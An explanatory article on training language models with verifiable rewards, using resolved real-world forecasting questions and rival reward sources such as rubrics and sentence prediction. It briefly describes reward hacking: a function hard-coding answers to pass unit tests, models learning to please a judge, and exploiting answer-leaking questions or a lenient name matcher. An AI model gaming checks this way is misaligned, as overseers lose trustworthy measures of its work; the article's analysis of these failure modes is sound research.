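# Real-world outcomes as a reward for training language models to reason

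## What are verifiable rewards and resolved questions?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Most of the tasks have come from mathematics and computer programming. Since 2025, several research groups have also tried scoring models on questions about real-world events, such as elections, product launches or tomorrow's temperature in London, whose answers become known later. In both cases, the score is a verifiable reward, which means it comes from comparing an answer with a fixed standard. A resolved question is a question about a real event whose answer is now on record, as determined by criteria written in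 advance.

### How a score trains a language model

Developers first train a language model on a vast body of human writing until it becomes good at producing the words a person would plausibly write next. They then train it further with reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error.

A baker fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each and has 9 rolls left over. How many rolls are there? The developers give the model this school problem and have it write, say, 32 answers. The model picks each word partly at random, so the answers differ. Some correctly give 177, while others leave out the leftover rolls and give 168. A short program compares the final number in each answer with 177 and awards 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the high-scoring answers more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. The process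 repeats with many thousands of other problems.

Most RLVR systems adjust the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025). GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. Levy's Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025), gives the example of a hard problem on which 31 attempts fail and one succeeds. The average score is 1/32, or about 0.03, so the successful attempt is 0.97 above the average and each failure is 0.03 below it. This difference is the attempt's advantage, and it sets the size and direction of the update. (GRPO also divides it by the spread of scores within the group, which matters a good deal when the tasks are forecasts.) Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards the line of reasoning that worked and slightly away from each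 of the others. If all 32 attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The model gets one score, based only on its final answer, which may come after thousands of words. That score applies to the whole attempt, so it also rewards any wrong turns on the way to a right answer.

Programming tasks work the same way with a different checker. Suppose the task is to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. A unit test is a small program that runs the function on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. Three tests might check that 2024 gives yes, that 2023 gives no, and that 1900 gives no, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A function that only checks whether the year is divisible by four passes the first two tests and fails the third.

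Before RLVR, the score usually came from a reward model trained on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on the training of a family of open models, introduced the name RLVR for a simpler method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function. A model in training can no longer earn points by exploiting a reward model's errors, but it can still exploit the checker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as the method's one remaining way to fail, in which an attempt passes the check without being correct. For example, if the check tested only 2024, 2023 and 1900, a leap-year function that contained nothing but the right answers for those years would earn full marks.

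The same guide lists formal logic, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games with a winner among the checkable domains. In most of these, the answer exists before the model starts, and a check takes seconds and gives the same result every time. Forecasting lacks both properties. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes its outcomes as delayed and very noisy. Noisy here means that a sensible forecast can score badly through bad luck. Levy places forecasting in a grey zone because there may be no fact to check a prediction against when it is made, but there will be one eventually.

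### What a forecasting question contains

The forecasting discussed here is judgemental forecasting, which *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) defines as predicting discrete world events, with both question and answer in natural language. This differs from extending a numerical series such as a sales curve. Researchers take many of their questions from public websites. On Metaculus, forecasters state probabilities and receive points for accuracy. On Polymarket, a prediction market, people trade shares that pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%.

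One question from the spring of 2026 was whether any model evaluated by the research group Epoch AI would score at least 40.0% on FrontierMath Tier 4 before 1 May 2026. It has four parts.

The event is a model reaching a certain score on a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the score is based on 48 private problems. For each one, the model submits a small program that returns its answer, and it earns 1 point or 0. These points are verifiable rewards of the older sort, and the forecast is about how many of them a model will collect. The deadline is the end of April. The resolution criteria are the rules for deciding what counts. Here they specify who runs the test, which benchmark is used, and the threshold to one decimal place. Metaculus usually adds a paragraph of background and some fine print for awkward cases. The outcome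 is Yes or No, which a training program records as 1 or 0.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported a score of 38% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, or 18 of the 48 problems. On 23 April 2026, a week before the deadline, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 39.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro, or 19 problems. Solving one more would have raised the score to 41.7%, above the question's threshold. The 39.6% appears to be the highest score published by the deadline, so the question resolves as No by its wording.

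A slightly later deadline might have reversed the answer. A Google DeepMind paper of 7 May reported 48% on the same tier, according to juhoplayground's Korean blog summary, *AI Co-Mathematician*. By mid-September AI models had between them solved every problem in it, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI had also changed the test on 12 June, correcting 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removing 7 others, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Scores of 40% before and after that date are different achievements, so a careful question writer names the version.

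Some questions never receive an outcome. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the organisers of a forecasting tournament that ran from January to April 2026 annulled 30 of its 327 questions. Metaculus also annulled the FrontierMath Tier 4 part of a later question, *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September*. An annulled question yields no score, so a trainer has to discard it.

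Yes-or-no questions made up 56% of the spring tournament. Most of the rest had numerical answers, such as the average American petrol price in April 2026 ($4.103 a gallon), and the remaining 13% were multiple-choice. Other researchers use open-ended questions, where the answer is a name, a place or a short phrase. Yes-or-no questions are the easiest to turn into a reward, and much of the early training work used them.

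### Knowledge cutoffs and backtesting

Testing a human forecaster is slow because the probability they state can't be scored until the outcome is known, months or years later. If language models had to learn at that pace, a single pass through a set of election questions could take an electoral cycle.

Levy explains that a model's knowledge cutoff offers a way around this. The cutoff is the date at which the model's training text stops, so the model has no information from training about anything later. Suppose the cutoff is December 2025. A researcher working a year later can give the model the FrontierMath question, add a few news articles from March 2026, and ask for a probability as of that month. The event is later than anything the model has seen, but the researcher already has the answer and can compute the reward within seconds. This is called backtesting, and it has no good equivalent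 for people because they cannot unlearn last year's news.

The model needs some information from after its training cutoff, because otherwise it would have to forecast the spring of 2026 from old text alone. Research groups have supplied this information in different ways. For their 2025 experiments, Turtel and colleagues gathered 10,000 questions from Polymarket. For each question, they drew a random date between its opening and its scheduled close, then gave the model news headlines from before that date. Levy tried a tool that shows Wikipedia articles as they stood on a chosen day. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search the web itself while it worked on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, with filters to block anything published after each question's cutoff. All of these methods depend on preventing leakage, the researchers' term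 for later information reaching the model, because a single article can give away the answer.

Resolved questions are attractive as training data because nobody has to label them by hand. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes time itself as a source of free supervision, since a forecast that nobody could grade in March has a definite answer by May. A mathematics teacher has to know the solution to a problem before setting it, but someone who sets a forecasting question needs only a clear rule for resolving it and time for the outcome to arrive. Backtesting removes the wait by using questions about events that have already happened.

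### Scoring a forecast

An arithmetic answer is right or wrong, but a forecast is a probability, so its score has to reflect how confident it was. The usual choice is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better.

A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question, so 0.25 is the usual baseline for a forecaster without skill. To turn the score into a reward, researchers put a minus sign in front of it, so the two outcomes earn −0.04 and −0.64 and training pushes the reward towards zero. The error is squared so that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability it actually holds.

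A score of 0.25 is easy to beat, and differences of a few hundredths can be substantial. In the Metaculus tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, so anyone who answered 33% to all of them without reading any would have averaged about 0.22. On 1,265 Polymarket questions, Turtel and colleagues measured 0.202 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and 0.151 for the market's prices.

Even an ideal forecaster cannot average a score of zero on uncertain events. If an event has an 80% chance of happening and no available information could sharpen that figure, 0.8 is the best possible forecast, but it still averages 0.16 over many such events, because it scores 0.04 four times in five and 0.64 once in five. A person who gave the FrontierMath question 80% in late April scored 0.64 because a model fell one problem short. That single result is not enough to determine whether the forecast was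 poor or unlucky.

Researchers can use many forecasts together to check a forecaster's calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Researchers sort forecasts into groups of similar probability and compare each group's average forecast with the share of events that happened. Turtel and colleagues used ten groups of equal size and averaged the gaps to get the expected calibration error. Levy ran a check of this kind on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Events that the model gave a 60% to 70% chance happened only about half the time, and a fifth of all its forecasts fell in that range.

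A useful forecaster needs more than good calibration. Someone who answered 33% to every yes-or-no question in the Metaculus tournament would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but their answers would not have shown which events were more likely than others. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which is one reason researchers train on it and report calibration alongside it.

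### Two separate claims

People who propose training models on resolved questions often have two goals. The first is a better forecaster, with a lower Brier score and better calibration on questions about events later than any in its training. The second is a better general reasoner, which also improves on kinds of tasks that were not in its training. Researchers call this transfer. Levy's thesis opens with the second goal. Levy doubts that skill in mathematics and code, however great, leads to general intelligence, and presents forecasting as a more general domain.

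Better forecasting does not establish better reasoning on other problems, and the DeepSeek R1 result gives a simple reason. Suppose a model says 65% for a large group of events, half of which happen. If training teaches it to say 50% instead, its average score on those questions improves from about 0.27 to 0.25. The model is now a better forecaster, but it may have learned only to be less confident. An experiment would have to test directly whether it also does better on a legal dispute or a physics problem.

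## Is reasoning training short of checkable tasks?

The case for training language models on world events usually starts from a shortage. Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. RLVR needs answers that a program can check against a fixed standard.
2. Most tasks with such answers come from mathematics and code.
3. The skill a model gains there does not spread far enough to other kinds of reasoning.
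4. A model that reasons well in general therefore needs checkable tasks from a wider range of subjects.
5. World events supply such tasks, because time eventually settles every well-written question about them.

### Who makes the argument

Levy comes closest to holding all five. Levy doubts that mathematics and code lead to general intelligence. This is a doubt about how far skill in them transfers to other tasks, which Levy did not test. The thesis measures only forecasting and performance on school mathematics problems that stand in for forecasts.

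In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues assert the shortage more firmly, but they claim less for the remedy. They say existing RLVR is confined to a narrow class of problems because it depends on an immediate check, and they suggest that delayed outcomes could extend it towards open-ended real-world decisions. Their experiments measure only forecasts, and they make no claim about reasoning in general. All four authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, which has a platform for generating this kind of training data, so they have a commercial interest in the claimed shortage.

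A strong forecaster has to reason about uncertainty, search efficiently for new information and revise its beliefs correctly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* concludes that training forecasters on a larger scale "may lead to emergent improvements in such capabilities". *Forecasting as a New Frontier of Intelligence* (2026), the call for papers for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes forecasting as a core capability of general-purpose AI systems. Its organisers do not mention scarce rewards, so the workshop is evidence only of interest in forecasting.

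Researchers with no stake in forecasting also complain of this shortage. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) calls it a "verification data-wall", and several of the rival methods described below began as attempts to get round it. Wide agreement about the shortage therefore doesn't favour forecasting over those methods.

### Where checkable answers come from

RLVR needs checkable answers by definition, and in current practice most of them seem to come from mathematics and code. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*, the 2025 paper by Turtel's group, says that researchers mainly apply RLVR where the outcome is deterministic and a program can verify it instantly.

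The line between checkable and uncheckable does not follow the borders of subjects, though. A good deal of mathematics falls on the wrong side of it. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, point out that most answers in the popular mathematics benchmarks are whole numbers or short expressions, which a program can compare. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose needs an expert reader. (A proof in the formal language of a checker such as Lean is an exception, because the checker inspects every step.)

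Checkable questions are also plentiful outside mathematics and code. Any exam with an answer key can supply them, including multiple-choice exams in medicine or law. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier work in which adding checkable material from outside mathematics extended the gains beyond symbolic tasks. Exam questions do have weaknesses as training material. Someone has to write each one, many test recall, and guessing earns about a quarter of the marks when there are four options. Still, reasoning training concentrates on mathematics and code partly for convenience.

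### How far mathematics and code training spreads

The narrow range of training tasks would hardly matter if training on mathematics made models better at everything. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using two open models. One was Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, which had been through little more than the initial training on text. The other was Gemma-3-12B-IT, which Google had already trained to follow instructions.

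The researchers trained both models with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems. Training ran for 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 answers per problem, for a total of about 1.6 million answers. They trained a second copy of Qwen on the same problems plus 5,000 programming tasks, where the reward was the share of ten unit tests the program passed. Then they ran every version on 18 benchmarks: four in mathematics, three in programming and eleven in other areas.

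Mathematics training raised Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, from 14.3% to 33.1%, and adding programming to the training raised it to 46.2%. Gemma's score rose less, from 25.9% to 28.4%. Mathematics training alone also improved Qwen's programming, raising its score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench from 29.4% to 35.3%.

The scores on the other eleven benchmarks, in per cent, were as follows.

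| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen, maths | Qwen, maths and code | Gemma before | Gemma, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Actions and plans (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Healthcare exams (HEAD-QA) | 36.1 | 37.0 | 36.7 | 39.2 | 38.7 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
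| Scientific knowledge (Science) | 42.2 | 46.4 | 47.7 | 36.7 | 32.5 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 61.1 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Spotting invented content (HaluEval) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 61.2 | 60.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 71.7 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Safety refusals (WildJailbreak) | 29.4 | 21.0 | 24.7 | 27.3 | 25.6 |
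| Safety refusals (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 70.6 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

Qwen improved on six of the eleven and got worse on five, and adding code to the training did not change which ones. Gemma improved on two and got worse on nine, although many of its losses were small. Training on the same mathematics problems made one model better and the other worse at planning, graduate-level science, tool use and common sense about time.

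Some of Qwen's gains may have little to do with mathematics. Its three largest were on questions about passages, common sense about time, and planning. After mathematics training, Qwen's scores on these were still close to Gemma's starting scores or below them. This would fit a raw model learning the basic habits of answering questions, which Gemma already had. The passage benchmark also scores an answer by how many words it shares with a short reference answer, so a model can gain there by being brief.

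Imitation hurt benchmark scores more than reinforcement learning did. When Cheng and colleagues trained the models to copy 40,000 worked mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model, Gemma's scores fell on all eleven benchmarks. Qwen's fell on most of them, but its science score rose to 56.1%, higher than that of either version trained with reinforcement learning.

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by looking at how models choose between methods of solving a problem. They compared 16 answers from the original Qwen with 16 from the mathematics-trained version on each of 240 questions. Training made the model favour some methods over others, and the average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, about one in eight of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the original model's 16, so the change was not purely a narrowing.

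Their mathematical model of this process treats training as a filter on methods the model already has. In the idealised case, the trained model keeps only the methods that training favoured and leaves their relative proportions alone. The probability of choosing a method that works on a new problem becomes

P(works, after) = P(works and favoured, before) / P(favoured, before).

Suppose that, on an unfamiliar kind of problem, a model uses method A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. Mathematics training then eliminates C and keeps A and B in the same ratio. If only B works on the new problem, the chance of picking it rises from 30% to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. If only C works, the chance of picking it falls from 20% to zero. Whether the training helps or hurts on a new task therefore depends on whether the task needs a method that mathematics training rewards.

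The filter can have a drawback even within mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, the trained Qwen was about twice as likely as the original to solve a problem in a single attempt. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the trained model solved 83% of them at least once, while the original solved 90%.

The experiment shows that skill in mathematics and code transfers unreliably in fairly small models trained briefly on one collection of problems. The result may not hold for models many times larger with far more varied training.

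The strongest models may behave differently. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. If that improvement extends to work that no program can score, either skills learned on checkable tasks are carrying over to that work or developers are training on other rewards. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because developers can use human preferences or model judges to train models on hard-to-score tasks and, as Levy notes, the leading companies keep the details of their reinforcement learning to themselves.

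There is therefore reasonable support for the scarcity argument's claim that mathematics and code are not enough by themselves. The argument then claims that the additional tasks must be checkable, but that depends on how well other sources of reward work.

### Rubrics and model judges

Rubric rewards can be used for tasks that have no answer to match a response against. A second language model marks the response using a rubric, as a teacher marks an essay using a marking scheme.

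*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model to turn roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents from an American government archive into about 100,000 questions. Each question came with a source passage and a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria. The model in training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was given only the question. A separate judge model scored its answer on each criterion, using the rubric and the passage. The reward was the marks awarded divided by the marks available.

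A rubric for the question of why lithium-ion batteries perform badly in the cold might give 4 marks for explaining that ions move more slowly, 3 for separating temporary from permanent loss of capacity, and 3 for mentioning the damage that charging in the cold can do. An answer that earns the first 4 marks and half of the next 3 gets a reward of 0.55, while one that earns only the first 4 gets 0.40. If only complete answers were rewarded, both would get zero, and comparing them would give GRPO no training signal. With the rubric, GRPO can push the model towards the better of two incomplete answers.

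Splitting the mark into parts also reduces random error. If a judge's mistakes on eight equally weighted criteria are independent, the variance of the error in their average is an eighth of the variance for a single criterion. But mistakes in the same direction do not cancel out, as when a judge marks up confident prose on every criterion.

On questions outside the training set, the share of available marks rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. Ordinary supervised training on questions and answers from the same documents reached 41.8%. Scores also rose on benchmarks that use answer keys and no judge. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, rose from 25.2% to 33.9%, and on its harder Diamond subset from 24.2% to 32.3%. Mathematics scores rose less, by 0.9 points on school problems and 2.8 on competition problems.

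The GPQA gains need careful interpretation because the untrained model scored no better than the 25% expected from guessing. It may have improved partly by handling the questions more sensibly. On the Diamond subset, the trained model answered 16 more questions correctly out of 198, a gain that luck could occasionally produce. The gain on the full set, 39 more correct answers out of 448, is harder to attribute to luck. Bhattarai and colleagues report a single training run, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs. They also used the same family of judge for training and for the held-out rubric test, without human markers for comparison, so part of the rise to 71.7% may reflect the model learning to satisfy that judge.

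Turtel and colleagues object to model judges more generally. They argue that a judge bases its reward on information the model already had and can pass on its own biases, whereas new evidence emerges over time. This objection only partly applies to this experiment, since the judge had a source passage that the model in training never saw. But a model wrote the rubric and another model decided whether the answer met it, so the reward can be no better than their reading of the passage.

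### Reference answers without a checker

Many questions come with a good reference answer, such as a page-long proof in a textbook, but no program can compare a new answer with it. Tang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, found a way to use such reference answers without a checker or a judge. Their method rewards a piece of reasoning according to how likely the model is to produce the reference answer after it.

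One example asks for the value of *c* that gives the circle *x*² − 10*x* + *y*² + 6*y* + *c* = 0 a radius of 1. The answer is 33. After the model writes out its reasoning, a program calculates the probability that the model would write "33" next. The reward is the natural logarithm of that probability. If a sound attempt makes the probability 0.5 and a muddled one makes it 0.01, their rewards are −0.69 and −4.61. Training makes reasoning like the first attempt more common because its reward is well above the average of the two. The update also trains the model directly to produce the reference answer.

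On competition mathematics, where a checker was available, the best version of the method scored about as well on test problems as reinforcement learning with the checker, without using right-or-wrong marks. On a dataset that a checker could only partly handle, it did better than the checker-based method, which had to leave out some of the data. On written proofs, it did better than training to imitate the reference proofs.

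But the method recognises only one wording of the answer. A mathematics checker can accept both 1/2 and 0.5, whereas this reward depends on the exact string in the reference. Tang and colleagues accept that ordinary RLVR has the advantage wherever a good checker exists. This wording problem is worse for proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may barely have a sentence in common. They measured success on proofs by the probability the model gave to the reference proof, which doesn't show whether the proofs it writes itself are correct. The method also needs someone to have already written a good answer.

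### Reinforcement learning on ordinary text

Ordinary text removes even that requirement. Cover the rest of a page, ask a model what comes next, and the page contains the answer.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, had a model reason before predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one, and rewarded it for getting the token right. They describe this as a route to general-purpose reinforcement learning, because it needs no specially annotated answers. *RLP* (2025) bases the reward on how much the reasoning raises the probability the model gives the correct token. If that probability is 0.2 without reasoning and 0.6 after it, the reward is log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. Reasoning that lowers the probability earns a negative reward. The *RLP* model was still ahead after it and the comparison models received the same further training, with the largest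 gains on tests that demand a lot of reasoning.

*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict whole sentences, because single words are often trivial or arbitrary. The model reads part of a document, reasons, and writes a prediction of the next sentence. In a second version of the task, it fills a gap in the middle. Few predictions match the real text word for word, so a judge model gives 1 if the prediction means the same as the beginning of the real continuation and 0 if it doesn't. Li and colleagues report a gain of 4.6% when they continued the initial training of Qwen3-8B-Base in this way, and a further gain of 3.4% when they used the result as the starting point for later training.

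An earlier draft from Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gives more detail for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Training it to predict sentences raised its score on GPQA Diamond from 31.3% to 39.4%, and on the 2024 AIME from 20.6% to 27.2%. Ordinary RLVR on mathematics took the same starting model to 27.6% on the AIME, and using the two methods one after the other took it to 29.9%. Predicting sentences improved competition mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems with a checker, but the researchers had added selected mathematics questions and answers to the web text, which may explain some of the gain.

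Sentence prediction is the closest rival to forecasting. In both cases a model predicts something that is already settled, and nobody has to label anything by hand. There is also far more text than there are resolved questions. But an author could have continued in many sensible ways, and the model is rewarded only for matching the continuation on the page. The model may also have memorised that page, since Wikipedia articles, one of the sources Li and colleagues used, are common in pretraining data. It cannot have memorised an event that happened after its knowledge cutoff. Sentence prediction also requires a model as judge again, although comparing the meaning of two sentences is easier than marking an essay.

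### Simulated environments

A program can also generate tasks and compute their results. This works for board games, logic puzzles and planning problems with fixed rules. The supply of such tasks is practically unlimited, their difficulty is adjustable, and answers can be checked exactly.

Cheng and colleagues used one such task, a planning puzzle called BoxNet, only for testing. It comes from Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning tasks with automatic checks. Some skill clearly passes between mathematics and rule-bound puzzles. Mathematics training raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%. With 1,024 attempts per puzzle, the share that Qwen solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%, and to 67% when the training also included code. Gemma's results were mixed. Its single-attempt rate fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, but the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose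 from 16% to 30%.

It is less clear whether skill learned on puzzles would transfer to the rest of the world. A simulator contains only what its programmer put in. The rules of a planning puzzle are complete and correct because they define the puzzle. A simulated election or labour market copies something nobody fully understands, so a model trained in it would learn the programmer's theory along with any general skill. Simulation is most reliable where the rules are already known, which is also where mathematics and code are strong sources of training tasks.

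### Tasks, graders or breadth

Tasks are the least scarce of the three. Bhattarai and colleagues automatically produced about 100,000 questions from one archive, and sentence prediction can turn almost any page of text into several more. It is also easy to find tasks on a wide range of subjects, since they can come from anything with a marking scheme or anything people write about.

The shortage is of reliable graders outside a few areas. Three of the rival methods cover more subjects by accepting a weaker grader: rubrics depend on a model's judgement, reference answers on one person's wording, and sentence prediction on what an author happened to write next. Simulators keep an exact grader but are hard to extend to the subjects that most need one. Still, the gains on GPQA and the AIME suggest that models can learn from imperfect rewards, so the fourth step of the scarcity argument is too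 strong. General reasoning may need training on a wider range of subjects, but not all of that training has to be checkable in the way arithmetic is.

World events look most attractive as a source of training tasks when the problem is seen as a shortage of checkable ones. They cover politics, business, science, sport and the weather, and their outcomes don't depend on a judge's taste or an author's phrasing. But the rewards are noisy, because a bad forecast can still earn a high reward even when the outcome is recorded accurately.

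Forecasting questions also vary more in subject than in the kind of thinking they require. A question about an election and a question about petrol prices draw on different facts, but both require a judgement about what will happen. Neither requires the model to design an experiment, find the flaw in a contract or write a proof. *Curating the Future*, the version of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* published at ICML in 2026, describes good forecasting questions as scarce and mostly skewed towards topics that are popular on prediction markets.

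## How are events turned into graded questions, and can the grades be trusted?

On 17 July 2025, Ukraine's parliament confirmed Yulia Svyrydenko as prime minister. Using that vote to train a model requires a question that someone could have asked beforehand, an answer to compare forecasts with, and a method of comparison. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and colleagues describe an automatic pipeline they built to make such questions from news articles. The questions it produced for training form the OpenForesight dataset.

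### From a news article to a reward

The Svyrydenko question came from a Guardian live blog. Its source and date place it in the validation set, a small group of questions the researchers used to choose between training methods. The training questions went through the same steps, except that a cheaper model wrote them.

The pipeline starts with a stored copy of an article, usually from Common Crawl News, a public archive of monthly snapshots of news pages. A language model reads the article and writes up to three questions about events in it. Each question comes with a short background note, resolution criteria and an answer of one to three words, which must appear word for word in the article. One example question is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The background note mentions only that parliament is due to vote. The criteria require a full name and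 make parliament's official announcement the source of truth. The stored answer is Yulia Svyrydenko.

A second model then checks each question against the article and rejects any that is in the past tense, has more than one right answer, or cannot be settled from the article. This check removed 60% of the candidate training questions. When several questions from one article pass, the same model keeps the one whose outcome matters to the most people.

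The next step removes hints. The question-writing model had instructions not to give the answer away, but more than 40% of the questions that got this far contained it word for word. The criteria might require a full name "such as Yulia Svyrydenko". The second model rewrites these passages with neutral substitutes, such as the sample name "Jane Doe" in a question about a deadline for Harvard. Rewriting and rejection deal with about 90% of the cases, and a plain text search for the answer catches the rest.

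During training, the forecasting model receives the question and up to five passages from stored news articles, all published at least a month before the resolution date. For the Ukrainian question, the cutoff is about 17 June. The model reasons, names a person and states the probability that the name is right. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, then checks whether the name matches the stored answer, because a simple text comparison would reject "Svyrydenko" or "Yuliia Svyrydenko", although both refer to the same person. The training program computes the reward from the result of this check and the stated probability.

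### What the filters change

Chandak and colleagues tested their filters by training Qwen3-8B on three versions of the data with identical settings. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, while training on 30,000 questions whose only filtering was the removal of hints made it better. The model improved most, on both accuracy and Brier score, when trained on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter, which took a third as many training steps.

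The researchers suspect that the model learned a shortcut from the unfiltered questions. If many questions contain their own answers, GRPO rewards attempts that pick a name out of the text and state it with high confidence. The validation questions didn't contain their answers, so the shortcut didn't help the model there, and its high confidence lowered its scores.

The benefit of the other filters is less certain. The 10,000 fully filtered questions all came from Forbes, so if the larger sets also drew on other outlets, the source may explain part of the difference.

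### Between the event and the reward

In Turtel and colleagues' version of this training, learning is driven by records of outcomes, although they describe it less exactly as driven entirely by realised outcomes. In OpenForesight, a journalist reports the event, one model turns the report into a question and an answer, and another model compares the answer with the forecast. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a wrong reward.

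Chandak and colleagues measured how often two of these steps work. They checked the questions by giving a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the source article along with each training question. It answered 95% correctly, so most of the stored answers follow from the articles. They checked the matching by comparing Qwen3-4B's verdicts with those of Llama-4-Scout, which graded their final tests. The two models agreed on about 97% of responses. The researchers also reviewed responses to the 207 validation questions by hand and found the grading accurate at least 95% of the time. The manual check is better evidence because two models can make the same mistake.

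If the two steps each went wrong 5% of the time, independently, about one reward in ten would be wrong. The true rate is probably lower, since some of Qwen3-32B's errors must have been its own misreadings. However, neither check would expose a false news report, because a model that reads a mistaken article will confirm the mistaken answer.

A proof checker such as Lean has no comparable chain. A person mainly has to check whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. A unit test is also exact and repeatable, but it covers only the inputs somebody thought to test. An outcome label is a less reliable record than either, because nobody can rerun the vote to check it. However, a model is usually unable to learn to exploit errors in outcome labels, as it can with gaps in a unit test.

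This advantage is clearest for yes-or-no questions. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues had a separate model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, determine every outcome from later news before training began. This resolver never saw the forecasts, and the researchers discarded events it could not resolve with high confidence. Each outcome is recorded as 1 or 0, so a formula can score the forecast. The resolver's mistakes add noise to the rewards, but the model being trained cannot earn a higher reward by writing answers that appeal to the resolver.

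Open-ended questions lose some of this protection because the matching model has to judge the forecasting model's wording. A model might learn that giving only a surname shared by two candidates is sometimes marked correct. Chandak and colleagues used a different matcher for their tests so that tricks learned against Qwen3-4B would be less likely to inflate the results, but such tricks could still earn rewards during training.

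### Late reports and loose wording

The one-month gap before the resolution date prevents leakage only if that date is right, and newspapers often report events late. Suppose a company settles a lawsuit in January and a magazine covers it in April. If the question dates the settlement to April, the forecasting model may receive a February article that reports it. The pipeline tries to avoid this by using the article's publication date or the resolution date given by the question-writing model, whichever is earlier.

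The dates recorded for questions are often wrong. When Chandak and colleagues had another model search the web for the true dates of their candidate test questions, about 70% of the recorded dates were within a month of the date it found. They removed test questions whose events had happened too early, but did not do the same for the training set because of the cost. Some training questions therefore probably came with articles that gave away the answer.

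Loose wording causes a different kind of error. One validation question asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff in an announcement by 30 July 2025, and the stored answer is India. Before training, the model answered South Korea with 85% confidence, and the matcher marked it wrong. But President Trump had announced 25% tariffs on both Japan and South Korea on 7 July, so South Korea also fits the wording. Partway through training, the model's confidence in South Korea fell to 60%, and it later switched to China at 30%. The researchers present this as a case where the model stays wrong but learns to hedge, though the model could equally have been losing confidence in a defensible answer.

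The validity check should have rejected that question. For the final test set, the researchers added web searches and a manual review, and kept only 302 of 1,000 candidates. They rejected some questions only because they were too local or too obvious. The training questions had no such review.

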